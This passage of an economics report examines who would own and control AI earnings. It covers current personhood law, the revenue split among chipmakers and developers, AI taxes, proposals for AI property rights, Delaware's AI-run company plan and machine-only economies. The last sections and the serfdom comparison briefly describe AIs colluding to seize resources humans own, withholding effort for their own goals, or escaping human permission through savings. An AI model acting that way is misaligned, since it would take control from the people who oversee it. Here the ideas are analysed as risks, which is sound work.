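AI can earn more than everyone else only in the models where it can do physical work. If AI can do only cognitive work, faster reinvestment means it takes over that work sooner, but barely changes how much it earns from doing so.

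## Who would own and control the income

Under present law, an AI system can't own property, so its earnings would belong to the company or person that runs it. This would be true even if AI workers produced as much value as people do, or more.

### What the law says now

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services. Corporations can own property without being human, but lawmakers gave them that right so that people could pool their money and limit their losses.

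Several American states have passed laws ruling out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a related bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A pending Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed a law to stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

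Other major jurisdictions don't recognize AI as a person either. China's Civil Code gives rights to people, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organizations. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU never adopted the idea. Its AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply and use AI.

Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an AI system can't be the inventor on a patent. It also rejected the argument that owning the system entitled someone to patent its inventions. A person who uses AI as a tool might still qualify as the inventor, but a company with millions of AI scientists working without human involvement might struggle to patent their discoveries in Britain.

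### Where a dollar of AI revenue goes

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that, at the markup they assume for 2025, about 67 cents of each dollar an American customer spends on AI pays for computing, including nearly 4 cents for power suppliers and data-center staff. About 7 cents pays the engineers who build and run the service, and the model developer keeps the remaining 27 cents or so.

Korinek and McKelvey don't separate chipmakers from data-center owners. The table splits the rest of the computing money between them two to one, in line with the earlier cost estimates for a chip and its share of a data center. The last column adds the computing that developers use to train new models.

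| Who gets the money | Cents per dollar of sales | Including training |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 42 | 84 |
| Data-center owners and builders | 21 | 42 |
| Power suppliers and data-center staff | 4 | 7 |
| Engineers who build and run the service | 7 | 7 |
| Model developer | 27 | −40 |

The companies that own the AI workers are currently losing money, while the companies that supply the computers are doing well. Developers pay out $1.40 for every dollar that customers spend, and investors cover the difference. Nvidia has recently kept more than 70 percent of its revenue after manufacturing costs. At that margin, it would keep about 30 of the 42 cents it receives, which is more than the developer has left even before paying for training.

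This split could change quickly. If chips became plentiful and only one company had a very good model, that company could keep much more of each dollar. Some companies collect several of these payments. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centers and develops models. Customers receive none of the dollar, but they gain whatever the work is worth to them above its price.

### AI as property

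If AI remains property, its owners decide whether to spend its income on more chips or pay it out as dividends. If shareholders want to spend the money on houses and holidays, the AI population will grow more slowly than it would if AIs could keep and save all of it.

Only a few people might make those decisions. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but dangerous scenario in which AI companies get special treatment from governments, buy firms in industries such as energy and logistics, and come to control much of the world's intellectual labor. He thinks we should worry about who controls the people who control AI, as well as whether people control it at all.

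Taxes could move some of this power back to governments. In the extreme scenario for 2030, AI earns $5.2 trillion a year in the United States. A 20 percent tax on that would raise about $1 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the federal government collected in 2025. The same tax on the $219 billion of AI computing in 2025 would have raised $44 billion. Korinek and McKelvey warn that governments can't yet use official statistics to work out how much an AI tax would raise. Countries without big AI companies might also find it hard to tax foreign ones.

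### AI with rights of its own

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that human-level AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They want to prevent a war between humans and AIs whose goals conflict with ours. They don't claim that AIs are conscious, and they point out that corporations already have these rights.

They illustrate the danger with invented payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off at peace.

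Salib and Goldstein think trade could solve this. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and each side might gain 3. After 1,667 such deals, each side would have gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. The AI needs property rights as well as contract rights, because otherwise its owner could take the computing time away.

The argument depends on how often humans and AIs trade and how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein ignore people's usual preference for having things sooner, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if both sides discount the future by 5 percent a year, one deal a week is worth only about 3,100 in total, however long they keep trading, so attacking is still worth more. One deal a day is worth about 21,900. Trade also keeps the peace only while humans have something that AIs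 want to buy.

These rights could have a large effect on who holds the world's wealth. If AIs stay property, they will own nothing, however much they earn. If they could instead keep $2 trillion of the $5.2 trillion a year after paying for computing, taxes and a share for their developers, and they saved all of it at a 5 percent annual return, they would have $235 trillion after about 40 years. That is half of the world's current wealth, assuming that wealth is four times world GDP.

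Salib and Goldstein also expect AI rights to make the whole economy grow faster. They argue in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* that AIs, like serfs, would work harder and invent more if they could keep some of their earnings. They cite an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18 percent. In their example, AIs with rights consume half of all resources, so people are better off once GDP is more than twice what it would have been without those rights. Reaching that point would take 73 years if rights raised annual growth from 5 percent to 6 percent, or 15 years if they raised it to 10 percent.

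But serfdom is a doubtful guide to AI workers, because a company can train an AI to work hard and rent copies of it to whoever pays most. Ownership may therefore waste much less of an AI's ability than serfdom did of a person's. The comparison works better for an AI with its own goals that holds back effort when its work doesn't serve them.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights, under which each AI would own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing it needs to exist. At first this would transfer little wealth. At $45,000 per H100-equivalent, the AI chips running at the end of 2025, with their buildings and networks, would be worth at most about $720 billion, or 0.15 percent of world wealth. But companies would have little reason to build more data centers if they expected to lose them.

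*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), by a neuroscientist and a physicist, argues that AI personhood would be disastrous, and also unjustified because human-like rights require consciousness, which current AI systems probably lack. This second objection doesn't apply to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would give AIs the rights of a corporation for the sake of human safety. Hoel and Aguirre's worry that people would lose control of AI is more relevant, because an AI with its own savings would depend less on anyone's permission.

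AI personhood could also let the humans behind an AI avoid paying for the harm it causes. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues this in a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner could spread its business over many of them. If each of 1,000 entities had $10,000 and one did $1 million of damage, the victim might recover only $10,000. The AI economy would then look more profitable than it was, because other people would be paying some of its costs.

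### Companies that AI manages

A middle way is for people to own a company and an AI to run it. In San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna has been running a small shop since April 2026 as an experiment. It chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, may create a legal form called an artificial intelligence company. According to Fortune (2026), the company could own property, take on debts and go to court at the direction of an AI agent. Its single owner, either a person or another organization, would have to give it enough money to operate but wouldn't be liable for its debts except in cases such as fraud or failing to fund it properly. These companies could operate only in a supervised trial and would have to log their activities.

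Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the plan's bill in Delaware's legislature as of November 19, and that it would keep many of the companies' records from the public. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out a conflict of interest, since the official who would run the trial wrote the plan with the head of Norm Ai, the firm building the trial. In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Argentina's president sent a similar proposal to the Senate in May (PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026).

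Under this arrangement, AIs could control far more than they earn. Suppose an AI manages a supermarket chain that adds $100 million of value a year, and running the AI costs $50,000. The chain's income still goes to its human employees, landlords and shareholders, but the AI decides whom to hire and what to buy. If AIs managed most large companies, they could direct much of the human economy while accounting for a tiny part of its GDP.

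The owner could still replace the AI, at least formally, but an owner who didn't understand the business might approve whatever the AI suggested. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that the distinction between managing someone's property and having property of your own can quickly disappear in practice.

### An economy without human customers

So far, AI companies have had to sell to people, or to businesses that serve people. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), Korinek asked whether machines could do without them. Economists usually treat people as the ones who consume and machines as tools, but he described both in the same way. Each uses up resources to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies work. In his model,

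resources used by people + resources used by machines = total output.

Total output depends on the work of people and machines and on things that neither can make more of, such as land. Korinek concluded that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible, and that the machines wouldn't have to be conscious.

Suppose 100 machines run their own mines, factories and power plants. They build 30 new machines a year while 10 wear out, so after one year there are 120. At that rate, their number doubles in about four years. This growth could continue without any consumer spending, and the economy would still have a GDP, because GDP counts new equipment as output.

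To create such an economy, machines have to produce something that a person wants or that lets the machines produce more later. Selling to each other isn't enough. If two AI companies each sell the other $1 billion of advice and nothing else, they have $2 billion of combined revenue but no value added, because each spends as much on advice as it earns. AI workers without bodies would also depend on people for chips and electricity, and would have to sell something to pay for these supplies. A machine-only economy therefore needs something like Shulman's robots.

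Korinek also looked for early signs of machine consumption in the national accounts. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019), he counted the 68 percent of US GDP that went to household consumption in 2018 as used by people, and the 18 percent for investment as used by machines. Counting investment this way is questionable because investment includes new houses, and most of the rest went into equipment that helped produce things for people.

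In Korinek's model, the resources machines can use depend on how much they start with and how quickly they accumulate more, or on what they can take outside the market. Land and energy would be the main sources of conflict. People who owned land could get rich by renting it to machines, but those who owned nothing might no longer be able to afford what they needed. One of Korinek's suggestions is to reserve some property rights for people, though those rights would protect them only as long as someone enforced them.

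### Control without ownership

Karnofsky worries in Cold Takes that AIs working together against people could gain control of resources that humans still officially owned. His concern applies even if the law doesn't let AIs own anything.

One reply is that money is useful only if other people accept it. To spend its earnings, an AI needs banks to make payments, suppliers to deliver chips and power, and courts to enforce contracts. People run all of these and could refuse to cooperate. Such refusals would be a serious obstacle for AIs that people already suspected, and income would be a poor measure of the resources they could use in a conflict.

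The obstacle would shrink as AI took over more of the work in banks, suppliers and courts. People would also have to notice the problem and agree to cut off the AIs, even if that meant closing businesses they themselves depended on. According to Hadfield and Koh (2025), it is still an open question what institutions an economy of AI agents would need.
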